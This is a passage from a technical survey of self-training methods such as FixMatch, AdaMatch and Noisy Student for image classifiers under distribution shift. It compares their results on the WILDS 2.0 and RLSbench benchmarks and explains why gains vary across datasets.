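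Augmentation mattered far more. With weak augmentation for both views, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. With strong augmentation for both, training diverged early, presumably because the network had to label images it could barely recognise. Removing either Cutout or the other distortions raised the error from 4.84% to 6.15%.

### Why the distorted copy helps

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose a theory in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* that explains the benefit by the features a network learns. They assume that every class has two features, either of which is enough to recognise it, and that most images show both while a few show only one. A car, for instance, might be recognisable by its wheels or its lights.

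A network trained only on labelled images tends to learn one feature per class, and which one depends on its random starting weights. That feature classifies nearly all the training images correctly, so further training does little to teach the network a second. For example, a network that has learned to identify cars by their wheels misclassifies pictures that show only the lights.

FixMatch starts in the same way, because few pseudo-labels pass the threshold at first. Once the network has learned to recognise cars by their wheels, it confidently labels unlabelled pictures that show both wheels and lights. Strong augmentation sometimes hides the wheels, and the network must then predict "car" from the lights. Pictures with visible wheels already have a low loss, so the updates come mostly from pictures with hidden wheels, and the network learns to use the lights too.

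Li and colleagues prove that, for a three-layer convolutional network with many classes and far more unlabelled than labelled images, FixMatch classifies new images of both kinds correctly with high probability. The same network trained only on the labelled images gets about half of the one-feature images right. The theorem assumes that one-feature images are rare and that their share shrinks as the number of classes grows, so it identifies a mechanism but doesn't explain the size of the gains on CIFAR-10.

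Their experiments support the mechanism. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes, 400 labels), enlarging the Cutout square from 4 to 16 pixels raised FixMatch's accuracy from 48.7% to 55.2%. They also replaced the random square with one covering the region the network relies on most. This raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.7% on Imagewoof, a set of dog photographs, with 250 labels. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was only 0.4 points, probably because the object fills most of the picture and a random square usually covers part of it.

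The proof assumes that labelled and unlabelled images come from one distribution and that confident pseudo-labels are correct. Under a shift, the same mechanism can raise or lower accuracy on the target domain. If wheels identify cars in both domains, FixMatch can use them to learn what car lights look like in the new one. But the tumour classifier from the earlier example, which relies on a pink stain, labels healthy tissue at the new hospital as tumour. When strong augmentation changes the colour, the network has to predict "tumour" from other features of the image. It may then learn to associate the shape of healthy cells with tumours, in addition to the misleading colour.

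### What breaks under a shift

*CaliMatch* (2025) bounds how much FixMatch's update can differ from the update that true labels would produce. The bound is proportional to the share of accepted pseudo-labels that are wrong. That share was 3.5% in the CIFAR-10 experiment at the usual threshold. In the earlier new-hospital example, 90 of 600 accepted labels (15%) were wrong, so the bound is about four times as large.

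A threshold of 0.95 limits errors only if the network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Modern networks tend to be overconfident even without a shift, and their calibration gets worse under one, as *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) notes. The choice of threshold can also make a substantial difference, so the FixMatch baseline in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) uses whichever of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 gives the best validation accuracy. Such tuning is difficult in domain adaptation because the labelled validation images usually come from the source, where the network's confidence is more reliable than on the target.

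A single threshold can also let through far more examples of some classes than of others. Suppose that the new hospital supplies 500 tumour patches and 500 normal ones, and that its stain lowers the network's confidence on normal tissue. If 400 tumour patches pass the threshold but only 50 normal ones do, "tumour" is eight times as common as "normal" among the pseudo-labels, even if every label is correct. The network learns to predict tumour more often, which lowers its confidence on normal tissue further.

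Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how such an imbalance builds up in FixMatch through the same kind of loop as confirmation bias. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, they made zeros the majority class and tracked the network's prediction for a picture of a 4. The network came to favour 0 whether or not the pseudo-labels were right. They measure the bias by showing the network a single-colour image, which has no features of any class, so the prediction mostly reflects how common each class was in training.

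FixMatch also has a built-in assumption that all classes are equally common in both the labelled and unlabelled sets. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, FixMatch's unlabelled loss without the threshold and augmentation corresponds to expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure.

Another difficulty comes from batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales its inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch. Suppose brightness averages 0.7 in source images and 0.3 in target images. In a joint batch of 64 source and 448 target images, the mean is 0.35. An ordinary source image therefore has unusually high values after rescaling, and the network learns from the labelled source images in this form. The batch statistics describe neither domain correctly, and they change with the ratio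 of source to target images.

There is little direct evidence on how much each of these problems lowers accuracy, but experiments with mismatched classes show that FixMatch can do worse than a network trained only on the labelled data. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) tests it with six labelled CIFAR-10 classes and a growing share of unlabelled images from other classes. The labels-only network scored 83.8%. FixMatch scored 87.4% when the classes matched, 82.4% at a mismatch of 50% and 78.7% at 75%, and its training diverged when there was no overlap. In a similar test, *Fix-A-Step* (2022) found a drop from 86.4% to 83.2% at a mismatch of 25%. The mismatched images show unfamiliar objects rather than familiar ones in a new style, so these results are only indirect evidence about domain adaptation.

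One possible remedy is to adapt the network before it makes the pseudo-labels. In *Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2024) add an auxiliary task that needs no labels. At each step, they update the network's feature extractor once on the unlabelled images using this task, make the pseudo-labels with the updated version, and then discard the update.

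### How AdaMatch changes the method

*AdaMatch* (Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) kept FixMatch's weakly and strongly augmented views but changed how it handles batches, class proportions and the confidence threshold.

**Interpolated logits.** Logits are the network's raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities. AdaMatch runs the source images through the network twice, once in a joint batch with target images and once on their own. Batch normalisation makes the two sets of logits, $Z'$ and $Z''$, slightly different. AdaMatch mixes them,

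$$Z=r\,Z'+(1-r)\,Z'',$$

with a new random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for every logit, and computes the loss on $Z$ against the true source labels. If a tumour patch has a tumour logit of 1 in the joint batch and 4 on its own, $r=0.3$ gives 3.1. Because $r$ keeps changing, the network has to classify source images correctly under both sets of statistics and everything in between.

**Distribution alignment.** AdaMatch multiplies the class probabilities of each target image by the ratio of the average source prediction to the average target prediction, then rescales them to add up to 1:

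$$\tilde q=\mathrm{normalise}\!\left(q\times\frac{\text{average source prediction}}{\text{average target prediction}}\right).$$

Suppose that the average probability of tumour is 30% on source patches and 60% on target patches. AdaMatch multiplies the tumour probability of every target patch by $0.3/0.6=0.5$ and the normal probability by $0.7/0.4=1.75$, then rescales the two to sum to 1. A patch at 60% tumour falls to 30%, so its most probable class changes to normal, while a patch at 95% falls to 84%. The correction prevents one class from dominating the pseudo-labels. But if tumours really are twice as common at the new hospital, it introduces errors, a limitation that Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge.

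**A relative threshold.** AdaMatch multiplies the threshold $\tau$ (0.9 in all the experiments) by the network's average top probability on weakly altered source images. If that average is 0.7, the threshold becomes $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. On a hard task where the network's top probability rarely reaches 0.9 even on source images, a fixed threshold would reject nearly all pseudo-labels.

The average can't exceed 1, so this rule can lower the threshold but never raise it above $\tau$. It helps when too few target images pass. When a network is confident on the source and wrongly confident on the target, the threshold stays close to 0.9 and the wrong predictions still pass, unless distribution alignment happens to reduce their probabilities.

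AdaMatch also brings back a gradual start, raising the weight on the target loss smoothly from 0 to 1 over the first half of training.

### AdaMatch against FixMatch

Berthelot and colleagues compared the methods on two collections of datasets. DigitFive has five sets of digit images, including handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, giving 20 source-target pairs. DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings, sketches and quick doodles, giving 30 pairs. All networks started from random weights. The figures are average accuracies on the target data.

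| Method | DigitFive | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 62.5% | 18.9% |
| Noisy Student | 73.3% | 23.9% |
| FixMatch with distribution alignment | 95.6% | 20.8% |
| AdaMatch | 97.8% | 28.7% |
| Source and target labels | 98.8% | 65.9% |

The baseline isn't strictly a source-only classifier, because target images also passed through it to update the batch statistics. The FixMatch version includes distribution alignment, so the table doesn't show how FixMatch would perform without it.

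On digits, FixMatch gained 33.1 points and AdaMatch only slightly more. On DomainNet, FixMatch gained 1.9 points, Noisy Student 5.0 and AdaMatch 9.8, but even AdaMatch remained far below the network trained with target labels. When AdaMatch's components were removed one at a time on six DomainNet pairs, at a lower image resolution, removing distribution alignment reduced accuracy the most, from 26.3% to 17.7%. Accuracy was 23.2% without the relative threshold and 25.2% without interpolated logits.

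Some failures don't show in the averages. With infographics as the source, the baseline averaged 11.8% over the five targets, FixMatch 8.6%, AdaMatch 10.8% and Noisy Student 17.7%. From infographics to sketches, AdaMatch scored 0.2%, about chance level for 345 classes, compared with 11.5% for the baseline. At the lower resolution, AdaMatch scored 19.9% on the same pair and the baseline 9.5%, so the failure isn't inherent to the two domains. AdaMatch can still help when initial accuracy is low. With doodles as the source, it raised the average from 5.4% to 17.3%.

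Longer training could also lower accuracy. When Berthelot and colleagues started AdaMatch from a network pretrained on ImageNet, it averaged 33.4% on DomainNet after 2 million training images but 28.2% after 8 million. Stopping each run at its best point would have given 35.6%, but finding that point requires target labels.

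## Eight real-world shifts in the WILDS 2.0 benchmark

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts come from actual use, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a later year. DomainNet is convenient for research, but shifts like its move from photographs to doodles are rarely needed in practice. In 2021 Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. They tested whether self-training could make use of these examples. The tumour images described earlier come from one of the eight datasets.

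### Datasets and protocol

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Unlabelled examples used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue patches | Hospital | 600,030 from the target | Accuracy |
| FMoW | Name the building or land use in a satellite image | Years | 173,208 from the target | Accuracy in the worst region |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | Camera | 819,120 from other cameras | Macro F1 |
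| PovertyMap | Estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image | Country | about 55,000 from the target | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads in field photographs | Place, date and sensor | 8,997 from the target | Average accuracy |
| MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's biological activity | Molecular scaffold | 517,048 from the target | Average precision |
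| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | Weight on each demographic group | 1,551,515 without group annotations | Accuracy in the worst group |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | 268,761 from the target | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Several of the other scores measure the worst case instead of the average. A method can therefore improve a classifier for most users without raising its score.

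The team tried ten random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset. They used labelled data from a third distribution to choose the best setting and when to stop training. In the tumour task, three hospitals supply the labelled training patches, a fourth supplies labelled patches for tuning, and the fifth is the target. This keeps target labels out of the tuning, but copying the procedure requires labels from one more hospital. The team then repeated the best setting with three to ten random seeds, depending on the dataset. The whole comparison, which included methods other than self-training, took more than 600 runs.

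The source-only classifier was trained with the same kinds of strong augmentation as the self-training methods on the three image classification datasets and on PovertyMap. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because methods that used unlabelled data got about twice as much computation.

The three self-training methods also differ a little from their originals. Pseudo-Label makes the label from the same strongly augmented copy of each image that it trains on. FixMatch strongly augments the labelled images as well as the unlabelled ones. Both have a confidence threshold, which WILDS 2.0 tuned between 0.7 and 0.95. Noisy Student has no threshold, and its pseudo-labels are hard instead of soft. Its first teacher is the source-only classifier. Each of its two rounds trains a student of the same size with dropout, whereas Xie and colleagues moved to a much larger student on ImageNet.

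### Two gains in nine comparisons

These are the scores on the target data for image classification, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no augmentation | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 33.7 ± 1.5 | 30.6 ± 1.1 |
| Source-only | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 ± 8.2 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 30.3 ± 0.4 |
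| FixMatch | 71.0 ± 4.9 | 32.1 ± 2.0 | 31.0 ± 1.3 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 37.8 ± 0.6 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
| True labels for the unlabelled images | – | 58.7 ± 1.4 | 44.0 ± 2.3 |

Noisy Student beat the source-only classifier by 4.7 points on Camelyon17 and 3.0 on FMoW, and tied with it on iWildCam. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch scored below the source-only classifier on all three datasets.

On Camelyon17, strong augmentation alone added 11.2 points, more than twice what Noisy Student then added. The augmentation includes random colour changes, which happen to resemble the staining differences between hospitals. It added only 1.1 points on FMoW and 1.6 on iWildCam, where no part of the augmentation matches the shift so closely.

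Noisy Student's gain on Camelyon17 is suggestive but not secure because results vary so much between seeds. Even with ten runs per method, its standard error would be about 2.4 points. FixMatch's loss of 11.0 points and Pseudo-Label's loss of 14.3 are more than two standard errors from zero even with three runs each. The FMoW gain is smaller than the Camelyon17 gain but better established, at about three standard errors with three runs. On WILDS's *get started* page, the maintainers advise against developing methods on Camelyon17 alone because of this variation.

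Noisy Student also reduced the spread on Camelyon17 from 7.4 points to 1.7. A hospital that trains and uses only one classifier might value the smaller spread as much as the higher average.

At the source hospitals, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch both scored 91.3%, slightly above the source-only classifier's 90.6%, but at the new hospital they scored more than ten points below it. A team that checked only source accuracy would have concluded that self-training had helped a little.

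### How much was there to gain?

In four datasets, the "unlabelled" examples have labels that Sagawa and colleagues hid. Training on those labels gives a rough upper limit for self-training, since it shows what the same network could achieve if every pseudo-label were right.

On FMoW this limit is 58.7%, which is 23.9 points above the source-only classifier. Noisy Student recovered 3.0 of those points, about an eighth. On iWildCam the possible gain was 11.8 points, and no method recovered any of it. On the text datasets, true labels added only 2.8 points for CivilComments and 2.2 for Amazon, so even perfect pseudo-labels would have made little difference. Camelyon17 has no such limit because pathologists never labelled the extra slides.

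These limits are generous in some ways. FMoW has 173,208 extra images, more than twice its 76,863 labelled source images, so some of the improvement would come from having more labels of any kind. On iWildCam, the true-label classifier trained for twice as long as the self-trained ones, and the team removed 108,452 photographs of species that don't occur in the labelled training and test sets.

The self-training methods had no such protection. Those photographs make up 13% of the unlabelled set, and any pseudo-label for them is wrong because the correct species isn't among the available labels. FixMatch can ignore the photographs on which it has low confidence, but Noisy Student has no threshold, so it trained on all of them. The same class mismatch had already hurt FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and it may explain part of the failure on iWildCam, although nobody has rerun the comparison without those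 photographs.

### Wealth, wheat, molecules and text

Self-training did no better outside image classification. A dash means that the team didn't run the method on that dataset.

| Dataset | Source-only | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.49 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| GlobalWheat, accuracy | 50.5 | 42.7 | – | 49.3 |
| MolPCBA, average precision | 28.3 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 |
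| CivilComments, worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | – |
| Amazon, 10th percentile | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | – |

The only gain, 0.3 points on CivilComments, is far smaller than the spread between seeds (1.6 points for the source-only classifier and 2.6 for Pseudo-Label). Noisy Student's drop on wheat is also within the noise. Its drop on molecules is only 0.8 points, but scores there vary by about 0.1 between seeds, so the drop is larger than the noise. Pseudo-Label lost 8.6 points on molecules, nearly a third of the source-only score.

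PovertyMap is a regression task, which makes pseudo-labelling awkward. A classifier's pseudo-label can be exactly right even if the classifier was only 70% sure, whereas a predicted wealth index is nearly always off, and training on it teaches the network to reproduce the error.

The text datasets hardly test adaptation to a new population. In CivilComments, the labelled and unlabelled comments have essentially the same distribution (92% of the unlabelled comments come from the same articles as the labelled ones), and the difficulty is that the classifier does badly on some groups. If it often mistakes harmless comments that mention a particular religion for toxic ones, its pseudo-labels will contain the same mistake. Amazon's target reviewers are new but come from the same population as the source reviewers, and the score depends on the reviewers for whom the classifier works worst.

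### Updated labels or fixed ones

FixMatch and Noisy Student both train on strongly augmented images with labels from less augmented views, but their results on Camelyon17 differed by 15.7 points. Sagawa and colleagues suspect the gap arises because FixMatch updates its labels continuously, while Noisy Student keeps them fixed during each round. Like Xie and colleagues on ImageNet, they think continuously updated labels may work less well. This is consistent with confirmation bias, because a student's new mistakes can't enter fixed labels until the next round.

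But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because Noisy Student also used dropout, had no confidence threshold and normalised labelled and unlabelled images in separate batches. Pseudo-Label normalised them together, and FixMatch did the same with its labelled and strongly augmented images. Both methods therefore mixed source and target statistics, a problem AdaMatch tries to correct.

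Results for the other methods in the comparison make this difference look more important. CORAL and DANN train a network to produce similar features for source and target images. They use no pseudo-labels, so pseudo-label timing can't explain their results. They also normalised source and target images together, and they scored below the source-only classifier on Camelyon17 (77.9% and 68.4%) and, very slightly, on FMoW. SwAV, a form of contrastive pretraining that normalised them separately, scored 91.4% on Camelyon17 and 36.3% on FMoW. So on these two datasets every method with joint normalisation scored below the source-only classifier, and both methods with separate normalisation scored above it. The six methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't settle the matter, but normalisation is at least as plausible an explanation as timing.

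Class proportions may have made the problem worse. Camelyon17's labelled and test patches are half tumour and half normal, but the unlabelled patches are a random sample from whole slides, which are about 95% normal. In a batch of 168 patches with seven unlabelled patches for every labelled one, about 10 of the 21 labelled patches would show a tumour, but only about 7 of the 147 unlabelled ones. Even correct pseudo-labels would train the network to predict "normal" more often than is right for the balanced test set. Noisy Student trained on the same unlabelled patches and still gained, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

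The hypothesis about timing does not reliably predict which method will do better. RLSbench later found that FixMatch outperformed Noisy Student on average. Studies of adapting classifiers after deployment tested fixed labels more directly.

### Augmentation and the choice of unlabelled data

Sagawa and colleagues also point out that the successful methods depend heavily on image augmentation. A rotated photograph of an antelope still shows an antelope, but there is no equally safe way to alter a molecule or a sentence. Even when a wheat image is cropped or shifted, the boxes around the wheat heads have to change too. The team therefore used no augmentation on GlobalWheat, MolPCBA and the text datasets. On GlobalWheat and MolPCBA, Noisy Student used dropout as its only noise. In earlier ImageNet experiments, it had lost about half of its gain without augmentation.

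PovertyMap and iWildCam show that augmentation isn't enough for self-training to help. On PovertyMap, augmentation made almost no difference to the source-only classifier (0.50 without it and 0.49 with it), perhaps because standard distortions suit ordinary photographs better than multispectral satellite images. On iWildCam, it helped the source-only classifier, but self-training still added nothing.

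On iWildCam, the bottleneck seems to be the quality of the pseudo-labels more than the origin of the unlabelled photographs. The team's explanation is that these photographs come from cameras in neither the source nor the target set. But the same photographs raised macro F1 by 11.8 points once they had true labels, so they clearly contain information that helps on the target cameras. The paper's appendix also describes the labelled and unlabelled cameras as very similar in distribution.

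The kind of shift may matter more. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) applied self-training to already trained classifiers. This improved accuracy on Camelyon17 but not on FMoW, and first experiments on PovertyMap and iWildCam showed no improvement. According to the paper, self-training works when the shift is systematic. In Camelyon17, the same change in staining affects nearly every patch from the new hospital, whereas FMoW's target images come from all the world's regions. Noisy Student's modest gain on FMoW is an exception.

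### The same code on DomainNet

Poor results for well-known methods may be due to bad implementation, so Sagawa and colleagues tested their code on one standard DomainNet pair, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 82.5% | 35.9% |
| Pseudo-Label | 79.9% | 36.1% |
| FixMatch | 80.8% | 50.2% |
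| Noisy Student | 82.0% | 39.7% |

FixMatch gained 14.3 points over the source-only classifier, reaching 50.2%, compared with the 45.3% that another team had reported for it. Noisy Student gained 3.8 points. Pseudo-Label matched the source-only classifier and scored below the 40.6% that the other team had reported, which Sagawa's team attributes to differences in tuning.

The check makes a serious bug in FixMatch unlikely. It also suggests that joint normalisation alone does not explain the losses on Camelyon17, since FixMatch used it here too and did very well.

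The DomainNet result doesn't show that the kind of shift alone made the difference, because the tuning changed too. The team followed common practice on DomainNet and chose the settings using labels from the target sketches, which it had avoided doing on WILDS. Some of FixMatch's 14.3 points may therefore come from better settings. The pair also seems favourable to FixMatch, which gained only 1.9 points in Berthelot and colleagues' average over all 30 DomainNet pairs, with networks trained from scratch.

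### Later results on the same datasets

Since 2021, the largest improvements on these datasets have come from better augmentation and better pretraining.

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) designed augmentations for each shift. For iWildCam, it pasted animals onto different backgrounds so that the network couldn't rely on the scenery around a familiar camera. Macro F1 rose from 33.3 for the best competing method to 36.5, and accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 75.3% to 90.5%. Both scores are higher than those of any self-training method in the 2021 comparison. The approach requires knowing in advance what will change, which is easier for stains and backgrounds than for most shifts.

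Contrastive pretraining on unlabelled images has been just as uneven as self-training. In *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis that also covers WILDS, pretraining raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 65.2% to 91.4% over 20 runs, but macro F1 on iWildCam only from 30.4 to 31.2 over 15 runs. The thesis trained its source-only classifiers without augmentation, so the Camelyon17 improvement isn't comparable with gains over the 82.0% baseline. *Connect Later* (2024) combines such pretraining with targeted augmentation and argues that each can make up for the other's limitations. No augmentation of the source images can reproduce some target images, and pretraining alone may fail to link images of the same class across the two distributions.

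By 2026, large pretrained networks had changed the source-only baseline. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. They froze it and trained only a small classifier on its features, using source labels.

| Method | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only classifier, 2021 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
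| True labels for the unlabelled images, 2021 | 58.7 | 44.0 |
| DINOv3, all weights trained on source labels | 40.5 | 43.4 |
| DINOv3 frozen, small classifier on source labels | 45.0 | 51.4 |
| DINOv3 trained with DANN on unlabelled target images | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| FINO | 53.3 | 52.9 |

On iWildCam, the frozen network with only source labels beats the 2021 network that had true labels for 710,668 extra photographs. FINO, the team's own method, goes further by continuing the label-free pretraining on source images, guided by metadata such as region, year and time of day. It needs no target images. On FMoW, though, even FINO, with its far better network, remains 5.4 points below the 2021 network that had true labels from the target years.

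Unlabelled target images still had mixed effects with the stronger network. Compared with ordinary training of all the weights, DANN raised the FMoW score by 5.7 points and lowered the iWildCam score by 4.9. Gardès and colleagues didn't test self-training, so their results don't show what Noisy Student or FixMatch would add to DINOv3.

On Camelyon17, the highest of these scores also comes from source labels alone. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) trained a Gaussian process on frozen features from Phikon, a network pretrained on about 40 million pathology images. The Gaussian process classifies a patch by its similarity to labelled ones and averages over many plausible classifiers. It reached 97.3% at the new hospital, over ten points above Noisy Student's 2021 result.

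Good features didn't guarantee that result. A small neural network on the same Phikon features scored 81.1% in a single run, about the same as the 2021 source-only classifier. A faster approximation to the Gaussian process scored 84.8%, even though it gave a randomly chosen tumour patch a higher tumour probability than a randomly chosen normal patch 99.4% of the time. It lost accuracy because its probabilities were too low at the new hospital, where 30% of tumour patches fell below the 50% cut-off. With features this good, much of the remaining error can come from a misplaced cut-off, and pseudo-labels made with that cut-off would train a student model to miss the same tumours.

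## The average gain over source-only classifiers in RLSbench

The self-training results on WILDS 2.0 come from a few comparisons, some of them very noisy. RLSbench (Garg et al., 2023) is much larger, with 14 datasets, 560 source-target pairs and over 30,000 trained models. On images, FixMatch raised average accuracy by 4.4 points over the source-only classifier, and Noisy Student raised it by 0.8. More than a third of FixMatch's average gain comes from a single dataset.

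### How the benchmark works

RLS stands for relaxed label shift, in which the class proportions change and the look of each class changes too, but only to a limited degree. Eleven of the datasets contain images:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the small photographs used in semi-supervised learning, with corrupted versions among the targets.
- Entity13, Entity30, Living17 and Nonliving26 merge ImageNet's classes into broader ones. One of Entity13's classes is "bird", for example, and the target can contain species that were not in the source.
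- Officehome, DomainNet and VisDA change the style of the pictures. In VisDA, the source images are computer renderings of objects and the target images are photographs.
- Camelyon and FMoW are the tumour patches and satellite images from WILDS.

The other three datasets contain online comments, census records and hospital records.

RLSbench changes the class proportions by drawing new ones at random from a Dirichlet distribution and resampling the target data to match. When the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is large, the proportions stay close to the original ones, and when it is small, a few classes make up most of the target data. RLSbench uses five levels of change, including one that leaves the proportions as they were.

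RLSbench tests 13 adaptation methods. On each dataset, all methods use the same network architecture and augmentations, so a better network can't explain differences between them. Accuracy on held-out source data determines when training stops. This avoids using target labels, but it can stop training at a point where the model does poorly on the target data.

The published averages pool all five levels of change in class proportions and include targets drawn from the source distribution itself, where adaptation has little to fix. Suppose a method gains 6 and 9 points on two shifted targets and nothing on a third that matches the source. Its average gain is 5 points, less than on either shifted target. An RLSbench average is therefore closer to the gain for someone who applies the method without knowing whether or how the data have changed, and is not an estimate of what self-training gains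 at one new hospital.

### The averages on images

These are average target accuracies over the eleven image datasets. The methods are in their usual form, without the corrections for class proportions that RLSbench also tested.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, with augmentation | 68.94% | – |
| FixMatch | 73.37% | 4.4 |
| CDANN | 71.40% | 2.5 |
| Noisy Student | 69.75% | 0.8 |
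| SENTRY | 66.14% | −2.8 |

CDANN uses no pseudo-labels, yet its average gain is more than half of FixMatch's and three times Noisy Student's. It extends DANN, one of the methods that did poorly on WILDS. In DANN, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell source features from target features, while the classifier's feature extractor learns to make them indistinguishable. DANN can do this by matching the wrong classes, for instance by giving tumours at the new hospital the same features as normal tissue at the old ones.

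CDANN makes such mismatches harder by also giving the discriminator the classifier's predictions. In Garg and colleagues' published code, the discriminator's input is every feature multiplied by every class probability, so 256 features and two classes give 512 entries. If the classifier gives a patch a 90% probability of tumour, the patch's features are multiplied by 0.9 in the "tumour" half of the input and by 0.1 in the "normal" half. The discriminator can then compare likely tumours in the source data with likely tumours in the target data. CDANN still depends on the classifier's predictions for the target data, so confident mistakes can harm it too, but it doesn't train on those predictions as if they were labels.

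SENTRY, a form of self-training, made the average worse. It distorts each target image in several random ways and checks whether the predictions match the one for the original. If most do, it trains the network to be more certain about that image, and otherwise less certain. This check can miss errors because a network that relies on the wrong feature can be consistent as well as confident. If it classifies a patch as tumour because of its texture, it may give the same answer for every rotated or recoloured copy. Even so, the check seems a more careful way to choose pseudo-labels than a confidence threshold.

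### Where FixMatch's 4.4 points come from

| Dataset | What changes | FixMatch's gain |
|---|---|---|
| VisDA | Renderings to photographs | 18.6 |
| Camelyon | Hospital | 9.3 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 7.5 |
| Officehome | Style of picture | 6.0 |
| Entity13 | Subtypes within each class | about 0 |
| Entity30 | Subtypes within each class | about 0 |
| FMoW | Years | −0.6 |
| Nonliving26 | Subtypes within each class | −1.0 |

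The remaining three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Living17, gained about 3 points on average. Over all eleven datasets, the mean gain is 4.4 points and the median is 2.7. Without VisDA, the mean falls to 3.0. Both 2.7 and 3.0 are better guesses than 4.4 for the gain on a dataset picked at random from this collection.

Even the 3.0 figure depends on which datasets are included. FixMatch gained an average of about 1.3 points on the six of the eleven datasets that derive from CIFAR or ImageNet, and 8.2 on the other five. Its average gain would have been much larger on a benchmark with fewer ImageNet variants.

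VisDA skews the average more in small-scale experiments. For researchers with little computing power, Garg and colleagues recommend CIFAR-10, Entity13, Living17, VisDA and the census data, which they say capture the main findings and failures. That selection is sensible for studying how a method behaves, since it includes FixMatch's best dataset and one where it gained nothing. But VisDA would be one of only four image datasets, so its 18.6-point gain would add 4.7 points to the mean, compared with 1.7 in the full benchmark.

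FixMatch did best where one broad change affects nearly every image, such as a different stain or a move from renderings to photographs. This makes some sense, because a photographed car still has the shape of a rendered one. If the network classifies the easiest photographs correctly, their pseudo-labels can teach it what cars look like in photographs generally, and it may then classify harder ones correctly too.

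A change of subtypes is different because a network that has learned "bird" from songbirds may have nothing that connects a penguin to the class. FixMatch can train it to give distorted and undistorted penguins the same label, but not to make that label "bird". This explanation agrees with the earlier suggestion that self-training works on systematic shifts, although it was made after the fact. The gains on Entity13 and Entity30 may also be zero partly because there was little lost accuracy to recover on their targets.

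### Noisy Student and the choice of baseline

Noisy Student's average gain of 0.8 points over the eleven datasets amounts to about 9 points in total, which is less than FixMatch gained on Camelyon alone. The same average could come from a gain of 9 points on one dataset and none on the other ten, or from a gain of just under a point on every dataset. A loss on a single dataset as large as FixMatch's gain on VisDA would have made the average negative.

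The average gain is also small enough for the choice of baseline to matter. The source-only classifier in the comparison uses strong augmentation, which helped on all three image classification datasets in WILDS. On VisDA, however, it lowered the source-only classifier's score from 58.47% without augmentation to 53.41% with it. Perhaps heavily distorting a rendered image removes useful details without making it look more like a photograph.

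| Average gain on images | Augmented baseline throughout | Unaugmented baseline on VisDA only |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Noisy Student | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The better baseline reduces FixMatch's gain on VisDA from 18.6 points to about 13.5, which is still large, and barely changes its overall average gain. The same 5-point change on this one dataset removes more than half of Noisy Student's average gain.

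The augmented baseline is still the right one for measuring what self-training itself adds. Someone deploying a classifier would instead want to beat the best source-only classifier available, but that classifier is hard to identify without target labels.

### Text and tables

FixMatch relies on augmentation, and there is no standard way to augment text or census records. Pseudo-Label can run on any kind of data, but its average accuracy on the comments, census records and hospital records stayed close to the source-only classifier's. It had also made almost no difference on the comments in WILDS.

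One likely reason is that a network trained with Pseudo-Label learns little from examples it already labels confidently. Most of FixMatch's advantage over Pseudo-Label comes from strong augmentation, which doesn't transfer to text or tables, so the image results give no reason to expect gains of 4 points there.

### Why FixMatch won here and lost on WILDS

The results from WILDS and RLSbench seem to contradict each other. On WILDS, of the three self-training methods, only Noisy Student had a clear gain on any dataset, and FixMatch did worse than the source-only classifier on every dataset where Sagawa and colleagues ran it. In RLSbench, FixMatch beat Noisy Student by 3.6 points on average.

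| FixMatch's gain | WILDS team | RLSbench |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | −11.0 | 9.3 |
| FMoW | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| DomainNet | 14.3 | 7.5 |

For FixMatch, the two teams' results conflict mostly on Camelyon17, the only dataset where one team found a gain and the other a loss. Their results there are 20 points apart. Both teams found a large gain on DomainNet, though the WILDS team used a single pair of styles and tuned on target labels. Both found a small loss on FMoW, where the WILDS score is accuracy in the worst region, and neither loss is clearly different from zero.

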